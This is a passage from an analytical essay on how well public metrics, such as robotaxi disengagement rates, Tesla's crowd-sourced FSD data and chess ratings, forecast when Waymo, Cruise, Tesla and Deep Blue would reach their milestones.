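| 2019 | 13,219 | 22,900 | 138,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 30,200 | 415,000 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 | 39,800 | 1.2 million |

The growth model was too optimistic for three years and then almost exactly right in 2020, which must be partly luck because the actual figure rests on only 21 events. By then, the forecast that assumed tripling was wrong by a factor of 14. The growth model did better because it ties progress to the miles driven, and Waymo's mileage was not tripling every year. It also used the true mileage, which a forecaster in 2016 would have had to guess. It still could not account for the move into San Francisco, and its figure for 2021 is five times too high.

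Even a good forecast of the disengagement rate would not have shown when Waymo would be ready, because the records end at a level of reliability well below what a commercial service needs. Merkel adds that the model treats miles driven in California as a measure of all of a company's testing and repair work. Waymo was also finding faults in simulation, on a private test ground and in Arizona. Merkel suggests that road miles may still be a reasonable measure, because many of Waymo's simulations started from disengagements on the road, but leaves the question open. The company had probably also widened the range of conditions in which it tested.

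The link between disengagements and accidents was also uncertain. Merkel considers a correlation plausible, but discusses a study by Favarò and colleagues that might suggest otherwise. It found that accidents in Waymo's reports up to 2017 had risen in proportion to distance driven, with no sign of improvement. Merkel replies that safety drivers had probably prevented many accidents that the software would have caused, and that other motorists were to blame for some of the accidents that did happen. This is a reasonable defence, but forecasters still had to choose between two public measures of the same cars, only one of which showed improvement.

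### ARK Invest's date

Keeney's January 2018 forecast went further than Merkel's backtest because it set thresholds and named a year. Keeney thought remote operators could handle the failures a car detects, because the car would ask them for help. To catch the "unexpected failures" that the car does not detect, operators would have to watch every car continuously, and network delays would still make them too late in most cases. Keeney concluded that Waymo had to make unexpected failures very rare before it could operate without a driver.

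A car that just meets both of Keeney's thresholds, 50,000 miles between detected failures and 240,000 between unexpected ones, fails 1/50,000 + 1/240,000 times per mile, or once every 41,400 miles. A car whose overall figure, the one California published, is below 41,400 must therefore miss at least one threshold. If that figure started at 5,000 miles in January 2018 and tripled every year, it would pass 41,400 around the end of 2019, which roughly fits Keeney's date.

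Keeney knew that improvement had stalled over the previous eighteen months, particularly for unexpected failures. The cars also seemed to have trouble with left turns. Keeney's explanations were that Waymo was taking engineering shortcuts by fitting its sensors to cars built by other companies, and that testing in unfamiliar places had temporarily raised the number of failures. Keeney wrote that critics could conclude from the recent evidence alone that driverless taxis would not be ready until the early 2020s, "if then".

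Keeney rejected that conclusion, partly on the suspicion that Waymo was testing on harder streets than it would launch on. Keeney suggested Chandler, a Phoenix suburb with good weather and simple roads, for the launch. Waymo's results in Arizona, Texas and Washington were also not public and might have been quite different. These reasons were plausible, but Keeney used them to keep the older, faster trend after newer data had contradicted it. Four weeks later, Claims Journal (2018) reported Waymo's 2017 figures, in which the distance between disengagements had hardly changed from the year before.

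### A fair date from a poor forecast of the metric

Keeney's forecast relied on remote operators, so the event that best matches it is a commercial service with nobody at the wheel. Waymo opened one to the public in October 2020, about nine months after the end of 2019. That was 33 months after Keeney's article, which had forecast a wait of at most 24.

The forecast of the metric was much worse. To clear both hurdles by the end of 2019, Waymo needed at least 41,400 miles between disengagements, but it reported 13,219 for that year, less than a third as many.

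The forecast date was reasonably accurate because two errors partly cancelled out. The metric improved much more slowly than Keeney expected, but Waymo launched without reaching the hurdles. It reported 11,017 miles per disengagement for 2018, when it launched its supervised service in December, and 29,945 for 2020, when it opened the driverless service. The 2020 figure was about 28% short of 41,400, though chance makes it uncertain enough that the true distance could have been that high. A forecaster who predicted every disengagement figure perfectly but kept Keeney's hurdles would have judged Waymo unready in 2020 and still unready in 2025.

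Keeney's hurdles were probably too strict for this metric. The comparison with ordinary cars treats every unexpected failure as a crash, although safety drivers also take over as a precaution. California's figures also excluded all driving around Phoenix, where Keeney correctly guessed Waymo would launch.

The pessimistic reading that Keeney rejected was at least as accurate about the date, since the October 2020 launch came near the start of "the early 2020s". But it was vague, and because it included the words "if then", a much later launch would not have contradicted it. Keeney's forecast was more useful to readers because it could be clearly proved wrong.

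John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, made a worse prediction than Keeney. Stern recounts in *Drivers Needed* that in March 2018 Krafcik told the *New York Times* that the company was confident in its cars and would move rapidly to a driverless service for the public. Waymo expected to start its ride service by the end of that year, and it did so in December, but with drivers in the cars. Stern watched eight self-driving cars arrive at the depot in about half an hour, all with backup drivers. Waymo told Stern that a fully driverless service was still a long way off, and gave comfort and convenience as a key reason. Its cars could take too long to merge when other drivers were assertive, and sometimes slowed down for no good reason.

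Krafcik's goal was nine months, but the public driverless service launched about 30 months after his statement. He missed by more than Keeney did, even though he had far more data, including the results from Arizona. The goal may not have been his best estimate, because chief executives set goals partly to motivate staff and impress customers. But outsiders had no other date from Waymo, and the public curve, despite its faults, gave a more accurate one.

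### What Waymo used to decide

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, which Waymo published in the month of the driverless opening, describes a readiness decision based on several measures. Engineers assess how well the cars avoid crashes, complete trips without a driver and obey the rules of the road. They set separate targets for each new service and give most weight to events that could cause serious harm. Waymo calls the targets conservative but does not publish their values.

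Waymo still uses disengagements in this process. When a safety driver takes over, engineers simulate what the software would have done otherwise and how other people on the road would have reacted. If the simulation ends in a collision, they estimate its severity. They can then compare the predicted collision rate with an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions. Under this method, a takeover that prevented a collision with a pedestrian affects the result much more than a cautious one that prevented nothing, although each adds one to California's count.

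The company then checks the predicted performance against each target, and its experts make an overall judgement. A board of safety, engineering and product executives resolves the most important safety issues. If the evidence falls short, Waymo delays the step. Waymo applies the twelve criteria it described in 2025 to major software updates, new areas and new vehicles. These are Waymo's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check how much each criterion influenced a launch date. They do explain why a public curve could fail to predict the launch decision. The targets were rates, so Waymo could have plotted its progress towards them, but outsiders had neither those curves nor the thresholds.

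Waymo also started small, providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona in early 2020, of which 5% to 10%, or 50 to 200, were driverless. By the end of September 2020 its cars had driven 74,000 miles without a driver, out of more than 20 million autonomous miles. Human drivers would have about 0.14 reported crashes over 74,000 miles, at the rate of 190 per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. The driverless record was therefore far too short to show whether the cars were safer than people when the service opened to the public, and the decision to open it had to rest mainly on supervised driving, simulation and judgement.

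Much better evidence came after the launch. By September 2026 Waymo was running driverless services in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). They were adding about 50 million every quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). The total was still less than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, so a company that waited for that proof would not have launched by August 2026, nearly six years after Waymo did.

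The record is already long enough to be informative about less extreme crashes. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and 82% fewer with any injury. The company chose the benchmark, but American rules require it to report significant crashes, so outsiders can examine them. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* counted roughly 60 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag over the first 50 million driverless miles, or about one every 830,000 miles, including those that weren't Waymo's fault. The article concluded that human drivers would probably have had many more serious crashes over the same distance.

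This record suggests that Waymo was right to launch below Keeney's hurdles, although crashes from later years can't prove that the cars it used in October 2020 were equally safe. It also shows that the disengagement rate is a poor measure of a service once it is running. Between 2020 and 2025, the distance between reported disengagements fell by more than a third, while Waymo expanded from one driverless service in the Phoenix area to several cities.

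## Cruise, Tesla and the rules for counting interventions

Cruise, a General Motors company and once Waymo's main rival, had a better disengagement curve than Waymo but a much worse outcome. Its cars averaged 5,205 miles between disengagements in 2018, according to *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a study of remote support for driverless taxis. Crowe reported that the distance rose to 12,221 miles in 2019 and 28,520 in 2020, and Choi put it at about 41,700 for 2021. In 2022, according to secondary summaries of the state's data, Cruise had nine disengagements in some 863,000 miles, or one every 96,000.

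The distance had grown eighteenfold in four years, doubling slightly faster than once a year. With only nine events, the true average for 2022 could plausibly have been anywhere from 50,000 to 210,000 miles, but chance cannot explain the whole rise. Easy roads are also unlikely to explain it, since Cruise was already testing in downtown San Francisco when the series began.

In 2021 Cruise's figure passed 41,400 miles, the overall distance that Keeney's two hurdles implied. In June 2022, according to a later Cruise filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (2022), the regulator allowed the company to charge for driverless rides in limited areas and at limited hours. A forecaster who had applied Keeney's hurdles to Cruise's curve would have predicted the launch to within about a year.

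The service lasted 16 months. On 2 October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company grounded its whole fleet, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned on 20 November, as Fortune (2023) reported. After a $1 billion budget cut, Cruise resumed testing in Arizona in May 2024 with safety drivers, according to the Associated Press's *GM-owned robot taxis will be on the roads again* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

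One severe injury is not enough to show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The regulators also acted partly because of what Cruise had disclosed about the crash, which no measure of the software could have predicted. Still, Cruise's disengagement rate was the best in its history shortly before the company lost its permits.

### What Cruise's rate did not count

California's count of disengagements suited cars with a safety driver better than cars without one. *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (Juliussen, 2024) explains that companies report few disengagements in driverless tests because only hardware and software problems can cause them. The count excluded driving under Cruise's deployment permit.

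The disengagement rate barely reflected Cruise's most visible problem in 2022. From May onward, its cars lost contact with the company's servers at least four times, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*. The outage on 28 June affected nearly 60 cars, which could not move for long periods because they had no safety drivers aboard. If each of those cars had counted as one disengagement, that outage alone would have produced more than six times as many disengagements as Cruise reported for the year.

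The rate also excluded requests for remote help. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Vogt replied that this was how often the cars opened a help session, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked. He said others were quick requests for confirmation, and a few needed a person to guide the car through a tricky situation. He estimated that the cars received remote help for 2% to 4% of driving time. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes his reply and CNBC's report, in which a spokesperson gave a figure of one session every four to five miles.

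Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each car needs help 2% to 4% of the time, an assistant is busy for 30% to 60% of a shift with 15 cars and 40% to 80% with 20. Vogt said the company was deliberately overstaffed to handle bursts of requests. These numbers look workable for a business, and Brad Templeton argued in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that frequent requests were neither a safety problem nor a commercial one.

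But Vogt did not say what share of the sessions a person had to resolve, so outsiders still could not tell how often the cars needed a person's help. The rate lay somewhere between one disengagement every 96,000 miles in tests and one request for help every four or five miles in service.

### The industry's case against the metric

In January 2020, Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial use, Claims Journal reported. Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134% in a year, so the criticism was hardly an excuse for bad results.

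Vogt argued that many takeovers prevent nothing. A safety driver may take the wheel as a courtesy to other motorists, or instinctively, as a passenger might want to when something odd happens ahead. He also argued that companies have an incentive to keep disengagements down, so they choose demonstration routes carefully, avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limit the manoeuvres their cars attempt. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* adds that he promised a better measure once the cars were ready, a statistically sound comparison of human drivers and Cruise's cars in the same environment.

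The incentive to test on easier roads is a bigger problem for forecasters than the counting of harmless takeovers. Harmless takeovers inflate the count, but the trend is still informative if their share stays constant. A company that moves to easier roads changes the trend itself, and outsiders will mistake the change for better software. Cruise apparently resisted this incentive by testing in San Francisco. Waymo also tested on the harder streets there, and its published rate got worse in 2021.

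Waymo made a similar criticism in February 2021. It said that its tests covered different vehicles, software and environments, so the disengagement rate in any year "simply can't be predictive of real world performance". That same month, Cruise advertised the metric that Vogt had dismissed thirteen months earlier. In a blog post, it reported more than 60,000 miles per disengagement for the second half of 2020, and no disengagements in the last three months of the reporting year. It called this a tenfold improvement on the year before.

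### Tesla's crowd-sourced curve

Tesla has never published a comparable figure. It sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and navigates while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. California exempts such driver-assistance systems from disengagement reports. Outsiders therefore rely on the FSD Community Tracker, a website run by Elias Martinez where owners volunteer records of their drives. Its best-known metric is miles per *critical disengagement*, a takeover that the owner considers necessary for safety.

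In October 2024 the tracker showed 138 miles per critical disengagement for version 12.5. That month Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that version 13 would improve on it five- or sixfold, and that Tesla internally estimated FSD would be safer than a human driver by the second quarter of 2025. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the FSD programme, said that by then FSD should drive farther between critical interventions than human drivers do between collisions.

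Electrek's *Elon Musk just said some wild things about Tesla's self-driving rollout* put the human figure at 670,000 miles, and a later article rounded an updated figure to 700,000. The "700,000-mile target" is only partly Tesla's own, because journalists supplied the number for a principle Elluswamy had stated. The metric would have had to double every 20 days to get from 138 miles to 670,000 in eight months. At Cruise's rate of improvement, the same increase would take more than eleven years.

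In January 2025 the tracker showed 724 highway miles per critical intervention for version 13.2, up from 85 for version 12.5. Musk wrote, "This is what exponential improvement looks like." *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing* (Hetzner, 2025) gave several reasons to doubt this. In cities the figure had risen only from 21 miles to 40. The older highway average also included software from before Tesla replaced hand-written driving rules with a neural network, and the improvement after that change looked much more linear.

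The claim also rested on a comparison of two versions, and any two points fit an exponential curve and a straight line equally well. The tracker figures reported for version 12.5 were also inconsistent. An overall average must lie between the highway and city averages, but Electrek's 138 miles is higher than both of Hetzner's figures, 85 and 21. The two articles must have used different builds, dates or selections of drives.

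Tesla's reported average distance between critical disengagements fell during 2025. Earlier builds of version 13.2 had averaged over 500 miles, while the latest, 13.2.9, averaged 342, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*. The newer figure covers 40,000 miles and so about 117 disengagements, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The software may have become worse, or the owners who reported data may have driven on harder roads.

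### A twentyfold jump and who was reporting

The tracker's main metric appeared to jump twentyfold with version 14.1, to 9,300 city miles. It then fell most of the way back when Tesla released version 14.2. Roth, a blogger who extracted the tracker's underlying records for 387 testers, examined three explanations for the fall.

The first possible explanation was a change in who was reporting. Only a small early-access group had version 14.1, whereas Tesla gave version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars with a 30-day free trial. Inexperienced drivers might take over more often, which would lower the figure even if the software were identical. When Roth removed all testers with fewer than 50 miles, the share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by at most half a percentage point. Roth concluded that new users did not explain the fall.

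The second explanation was that the software had become worse. Seventeen testers had usable records for both version 13 and version 14, and their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence against a decline between 14.1 and 14.2, because it compares all of version 14 with version 13 and leaves out testers who had no critical disengagement on one of the versions. Roth did find a real but temporary decline in a later build, 14.3.2, which affected ordinary disengagements more than critical ones.

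Roth favoured the third explanation, that the 9,300-mile average came from too few drives. When critical events are rare, one more or one fewer can halve or double the average. As drives accumulated, the figure settled at 1,500 to 2,000 miles, still five to eight times better than version 13.

Small samples probably explain much of the spike, but changes in who was reporting and where they drove may also have contributed a good deal. Roth's test does not rule this out, because an owner can pass the 50-mile filter within days of starting a free trial, and the filter does not separate early-access enthusiasts from everyone else. Roth also describes the first group's drives as unusually clean and accepts that the wider release brought in more varied conditions. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who extended the curve from version 14.1 would have started from a value about five times too high.

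Roth then fitted a trend to six versions, from 128 miles per critical disengagement for version 10.12 to 1,950 for version 14 in June 2026, giving most weight to the recent ones. In this fit, miles per critical disengagement doubled every 0.97 years. Roth set the threshold at Waymo's rate around the time it removed its drivers, which was about 30,000 city miles, and converted that to 48,000 miles on all roads. Tesla was short by a factor of 24.6, or 4.6 doublings, so Roth forecast that it would reach the threshold around 2031.

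Roth's 90% range for that date, 2030 to 2033, is too narrow by the analysis's own figures. Roth reports that the range for the metric spans about a factor of 100 by 2032, which is more than six years of growth at a doubling time of 0.97 years. Centering those six years on 2031 would give a range of roughly 2028 to 2034.

### Thresholds that moved

On Roth's trend, Tesla's owners would not reach 700,000 miles between critical disengagements until about 2034. But that threshold, like Keeney's, counts every critical intervention as a crash. Roth estimated that FSD has about 2,700 critical disengagements for every serious crash, based on Tesla's report of one such crash per 5.3 million miles. That ratio is too high, because it includes only the crashes that happened despite a watching driver and leaves out the unknown number that takeovers prevented. The right conversion rate lies between one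 and 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. At Roth's doubling time, the two ends of that range give dates eleven years apart.

Musk has also used the total distance driven by Tesla's fleet as a threshold. In his 2016 plan for the company, he expected regulators worldwide to require about six billion miles. In January 2026 he said safe unsupervised driving would need roughly ten billion miles of training data. Fleet mileage is easy to forecast, since Tesla can count its cars and estimate how far owners drive. But it measures how much testing a company has done, not how well the cars drive. A reliability growth model plots mileage on the horizontal axis, and a team can drive ten billion miles without reaching any particular failure rate.

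Musk's change from six to ten billion miles also makes the forecast harder to score. The first figure referred to regulatory approval and the second to training data, so he could defend both. But a reader who took six billion as the point of readiness would have seen the target rise by two-thirds as the fleet approached it.

### What Tesla delivered

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a safety monitor in each. Rides without a monitor began in early 2026, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Progress was slow at first, but in August Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

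James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that Tesla's unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September. By 21 October it was nearly two million. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not establish whether these included supervised miles, but they probably did, because the unsupervised total grew by only about 21,000 miles a day from early September to late October, while the whole fleet was driving nearly 80,000 a day in mid-October.

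| What Musk or Tesla forecast | When | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A million robotaxis in 2020 | April 2019 | Just over 1,300 |
| FSD safer than a human driver by mid-2025 | October 2024 | About 1,950 miles per critical disengagement in June 2026, against a target near 700,000 |
| Unsupervised driving in Texas in 2025 | October 2024 | Rides without a monitor began in Austin in early 2026 |
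| Unsupervised driving in California in 2025 | October 2024 | Safety drivers still in every Tesla taxi in October 2026 |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' cars by mid-2027 | October 2026 | Not yet due |

The forecast date for Texas was off by a few months at most, while the forecast of the metric was off by a factor of more than 300. Waymo's record was similar, with a fair forecast of the date and a poor one of the rate. Both companies launched in areas they had chosen, under easier conditions than those behind the public figures. Tesla's taxis keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*), whereas the tracker's volunteers drive all over North America.

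That difference matters most to the people who bought FSD. In December 2026 they still have to supervise it. Tesla now promises unsupervised use in the second quarter of 2027, but Elluswamy said that owners would add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, and that the cars would drive themselves only where the fleet already operates. Tesla also said it might deliver the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use it.

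### The dispute over crashes

Tesla's defenders can reply that crashes matter more than takeovers. In July 2026 Elluswamy said that the taxis had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, drivers would average about 0.7 reported crashes over that distance and would have none about half the time. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of relative safety, and its value depends heavily on what Tesla counts as notable. The fleet has since passed 1.6 million miles, the distance at which a record with no reported crashes at all would be informative.

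Critics cite *Tesla's record month* (Lambert 2026), which counted a monthly record of 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The count is not adjusted for mileage, so it could rise as the software is used more, even if each mile became safer. It also includes crashes involving the older Autopilot system, and human drivers were supervising the cars.

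Tesla's figure of one serious crash per 5.3 million miles counts only crashes that set off an airbag or required a tow. It also measures the software and a human driver working together. Comparing it with the 700,000 miles between human collisions would overstate the software's safety, since the human figure includes milder crashes as well.

One analysis of federal data in early 2026 estimated that the taxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with monitors aboard. The comparison may be skewed because taxi companies have to report minor bumps, which ordinary drivers often don't. The monitored rides also took place earlier than most of the unsupervised ones. Neither side has yet settled the matter by comparing the crash rate of unsupervised cars, based on a full list of crashes and their mileage, with that of human drivers on the same streets.

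### Private metrics

A company's internal figures may be good even if its public ones are poor. Several of the faults described so far arise because the figures are published. Companies have some discretion over which takeovers to report, and they benefit from testing on easy routes because journalists rank them by the result. Engineers who want to know whether their software works have no reason to distort their own figures like this. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted every exit from autonomous mode as a disengagement, a broader definition than California's. For 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, it combined the contacts that happened with those that Waymo's simulations predicted would have happened without a takeover. Waymo could therefore reject the state's rate as uninformative and still learn a lot from disengagements.

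Even with better data, insiders see few of the most serious failures, and their private thresholds can be as wrong as public ones. Cruise knew how often its cars stalled or needed help, and it still expanded a service that lost its permits within 16 months.

Tesla's case is harder to interpret. The company was clearly tracking miles between necessary interventions, because its roadmap for September 2024 promised to roughly triple them, though it didn't give the starting value. Hetzner took Musk's praise for the tracker as a sign that it broadly matched Tesla's internal results. If it did, those results gave no support for a nearly five-thousandfold improvement in eight months. Musk's "internal estimate" may have relied on another metric that misled the company, or it may have been a goal presented as an estimate. The missed date is better evidence of a problem inside Tesla than of a flaw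 in the tracker, but it doesn't show whether the problem was in the measurement or in what executives chose to say about it.

### California changes the count

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report any *dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure*, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In test cars, such a failure counts only when the test driver takes over in response. Precautionary takeovers no longer count. Industry commenters had proposed the new metric, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine events.

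The DMV described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but companies such as Waymo had already been filtering out routine events. The new definition may make that filtering more consistent, but someone at the company still has to decide whether a takeover followed a malfunction. The definition could also miss a dangerous kind of error. A car with working sensors and computers may make a wrong prediction, with high confidence, about what another road user is about to do, and it is unclear whether that would qualify as a malfunction.

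Other new measures fill some of the gaps. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists reports of hard braking and, for driverless cars, of *immobilizations*, which would have included stalls like Cruise's in 2022. Companies must also submit a structured safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Before a commercial launch, an ordinary car needs 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Human drivers would have about 0.1 reported crashes over 50,000 miles, so the mileage requirement can expose a bad system, but evidence that a system is good must come mostly from the safety case.

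The change breaks a data series that outsiders had followed for more than a decade, and they will need several years of the new reports to see a trend. Tesla won't appear in those reports for now because its taxis in the San Francisco area still run as supervised driver assistance. Lambert says Tesla keeps them at that level because it is reluctant to give the DMV the data that a higher level of automation would require.

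## The Deep Blue team's 1990 forecast

Chess ratings avoid some of the problems of road-test data. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a program earns its rating against outside opponents. In October 1990 Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who had built the strongest chess computer of the day, used its record to forecast in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that their next machine would play at a level of 3400 if past trends held. They believed that, with other planned improvements, it would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

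Their machine, Deep Thought, began as a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University, and three of the article's four authors had since joined IBM. By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title. Its US Chess Federation rating was 2552, compared with about 1500 for an average tournament player. It had performed at a level above 2600 in games since August 1988, when it reached 750,000 positions per second.

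A gap between two ratings implies an expected score. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains the formula. If a player's rating is *x* points above an opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point, the player should average

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

points per game. A lead of 200 points gives 76% of the points, and a lead of 500 gives 95%. The team noted that 3400 was about 500 points above Kasparov's record, so its curve implied a rout.

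### From speed to rating

A chess program examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on, and then scores the positions it reaches. Each extra half-move, or *ply*, multiplies the number of positions by about 38. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, which cuts the factor to about six. In the 1970s programmers had found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Together, these two figures give a rule:

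rating gain = 200 · log₆(speed-up)

A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds about 3.9 plies, or 770 points. The planned machine would search a billion positions per second, 1,333 times Deep Thought's speed, adding 4.0 plies, or 800 points. Adding 800 to Deep Thought's 2600 gives the forecast of 3400.

There was already evidence that the gains might shrink. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had matched his machine Belle against itself at different search depths and found the same 200 points per ply at first, but much smaller gains beyond eight plies. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) explains why this did not persuade the team. Deep Thought and Hitech, a rival machine from Carnegie Mellon, both played well above the level that Belle's results implied for their speed. This was a good reason to doubt that gains would shrink as Thompson had found, but the planned machine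 was to search 14 or 15 plies, so the team still had to extrapolate a long way.

Other researchers expected less from speed. Regan cites a paper, also published in 1990, in which Hitech's designer, Hans Berliner, and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Murray Campbell of the Deep Thought team co-wrote both that paper and the team's forecast. In *Speculation*, Robinson (1995) extrapolated Thompson's results and estimated that above a rating of 2500 each doubling of speed adds about 40 points, compared with 77 under the team's rule.

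### Two matches with Kasparov

The new machine, Deep Blue, first played Kasparov in February 1996 and lost 4–2. In an interview three weeks later (Horgan 1996, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*), Campbell said it searched roughly 20 billion positions per move, or about 110 million per second at three minutes a move. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions per second and its theoretical maximum as about a billion.

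Scoring 3.5 out of 6 implies a rating about 60 points above the opponent's. Hsu put Kasparov's rating at around 2815 and therefore Deep Blue's performance at about 2875, but he warned against taking a rating from six games too seriously.

That figure is on the international scale, while the 1990 forecast used the American one, on which Kasparov's record came to about 2900. Subtracting 2875 from 3400 would overstate the error by about 85 points. The table avoids this by measuring everything relative to Kasparov.

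| Machine | Positions per second | Lead over Kasparov by the 1990 rule | Expected score in six games | Actual score | Lead implied by the actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for 1992 | 1 billion | 500 | 5.7 | none | none |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | about 100 million | 250 | 4.8 | 2 | −120 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 320 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 60 |

Chance could account for part of the gap in either match. If Deep Blue had lost one of the games it won in 1997, its estimated rating would have been 60 points below Kasparov's instead of 60 above. But the rule implied that Deep Blue would score about 10 of the 12 points over the two matches, and it scored 5.5, a shortfall too large to explain by chance.

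Regan's analysis of the moves also suggests that the rule overestimated Deep Blue's strength. It compares each player's choices with those of a later, stronger program, and rates Deep Blue's play in 1997 at 2850, plus or minus 190 points. The rule predicted a 320-point lead, which would have put Deep Blue at about 3135 on the international scale, well above that range. However, Regan's method partly measures how closely a player resembles the stronger program.

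### Splitting the error

The forecast lead was 500 points and the lead in 1997 was about 60, so the forecast was roughly 440 points too high. The team did not divide this error between its causes, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of the planned speed. By the team's rule, this reduced its search depth by log₆(5), or 0.9 plies, which accounts for 180 points of the error. The other 260 points are the amount by which Deep Blue's lead fell short of the lead the rule gives for its actual speed.

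The weaker return on speed was therefore the larger source of error. Deep Blue was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, which should have added about 620 points. Measured against Kasparov, it gained about 360, which is 115 per ply or 44 per doubling of speed, close to Robinson's 40. If each ply added only 115 points, the shortfall in speed accounts for about 100 points of the error instead of 180, and the weaker return accounts for even more of it.

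Even 44 points per doubling probably overstates the effect of speed, because Deep Blue also had much more chess knowledge than Deep Thought. The 1990 rule described how speed affected the programs of its time, but the programs were changing too. Hsu says that after the 1996 match the team put knowledge first and speed second. Better software can also make up for slower hardware. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a much later chess program could have matched Kasparov's rating on a desktop computer from 1994.

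Part of the loss may have come from the rule's first step, converting speed into depth. The 1990 article predicted a depth of 14 or 15 plies, but Deep Blue's basic search reached only about 12 in 1997. Searching more slowly than forecast explains about one of the missing plies. The rest may be missing because the team chose to spend more of the search on forcing sequences, which Deep Blue followed to about 40 plies.

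### An opponent who could prepare

Under the rating formula, a given rating lead predicts the same score against any opponent, but Kasparov could study the machine and adapt. The 1996 match was level after four games. Hsu says that Kasparov then pinpointed Deep Blue's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Some of the 260 points may therefore reflect Kasparov's skill at beating this type of opponent, and the match scores cannot separate that effect from extra speed adding less playing strength than expected.

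The team had allowed for this in its 1995 paper. Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought in an exhibition in October 1989, when the rating gap was about 350 points. He had studied all the machine's games beforehand, and the team guessed that this could have been worth another 200 points. Closing a 550-point gap takes about three more plies of search, which requires 6³, or 216, times the speed. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions per second by this account, so a machine would need to search at least 150 million per second to equal Kasparov.

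This was a much better forecast than the one from 1990. With equality at 150 million positions per second, the rule puts Deep Blue about 45 points behind Kasparov at its 1996 speed of 100 million and about 30 points ahead at its 1997 speed of 200 million. The match scores correspond to 120 points behind and 60 points ahead. The close agreement in 1997 must be partly luck, because the 200-point allowance was least justified in that match, when Kasparov had no earlier games by the new version to study.

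### Why the machine was late

Deep Blue beat Kasparov about four and a half years after the end of 1992. Much of the delay came from the hardware. The team had designed Deep Thought's main chip in about six months, but Deep Blue's took more than three years. The new chip had over a million transistors, compared with about 36,000 in the old one, and it could evaluate positions and control a search as well as generate moves. In the meantime the team built Deep Thought 2, which searched 3 to 5 million positions per second and was still about 200 rating points weaker than Kasparov in 1995.

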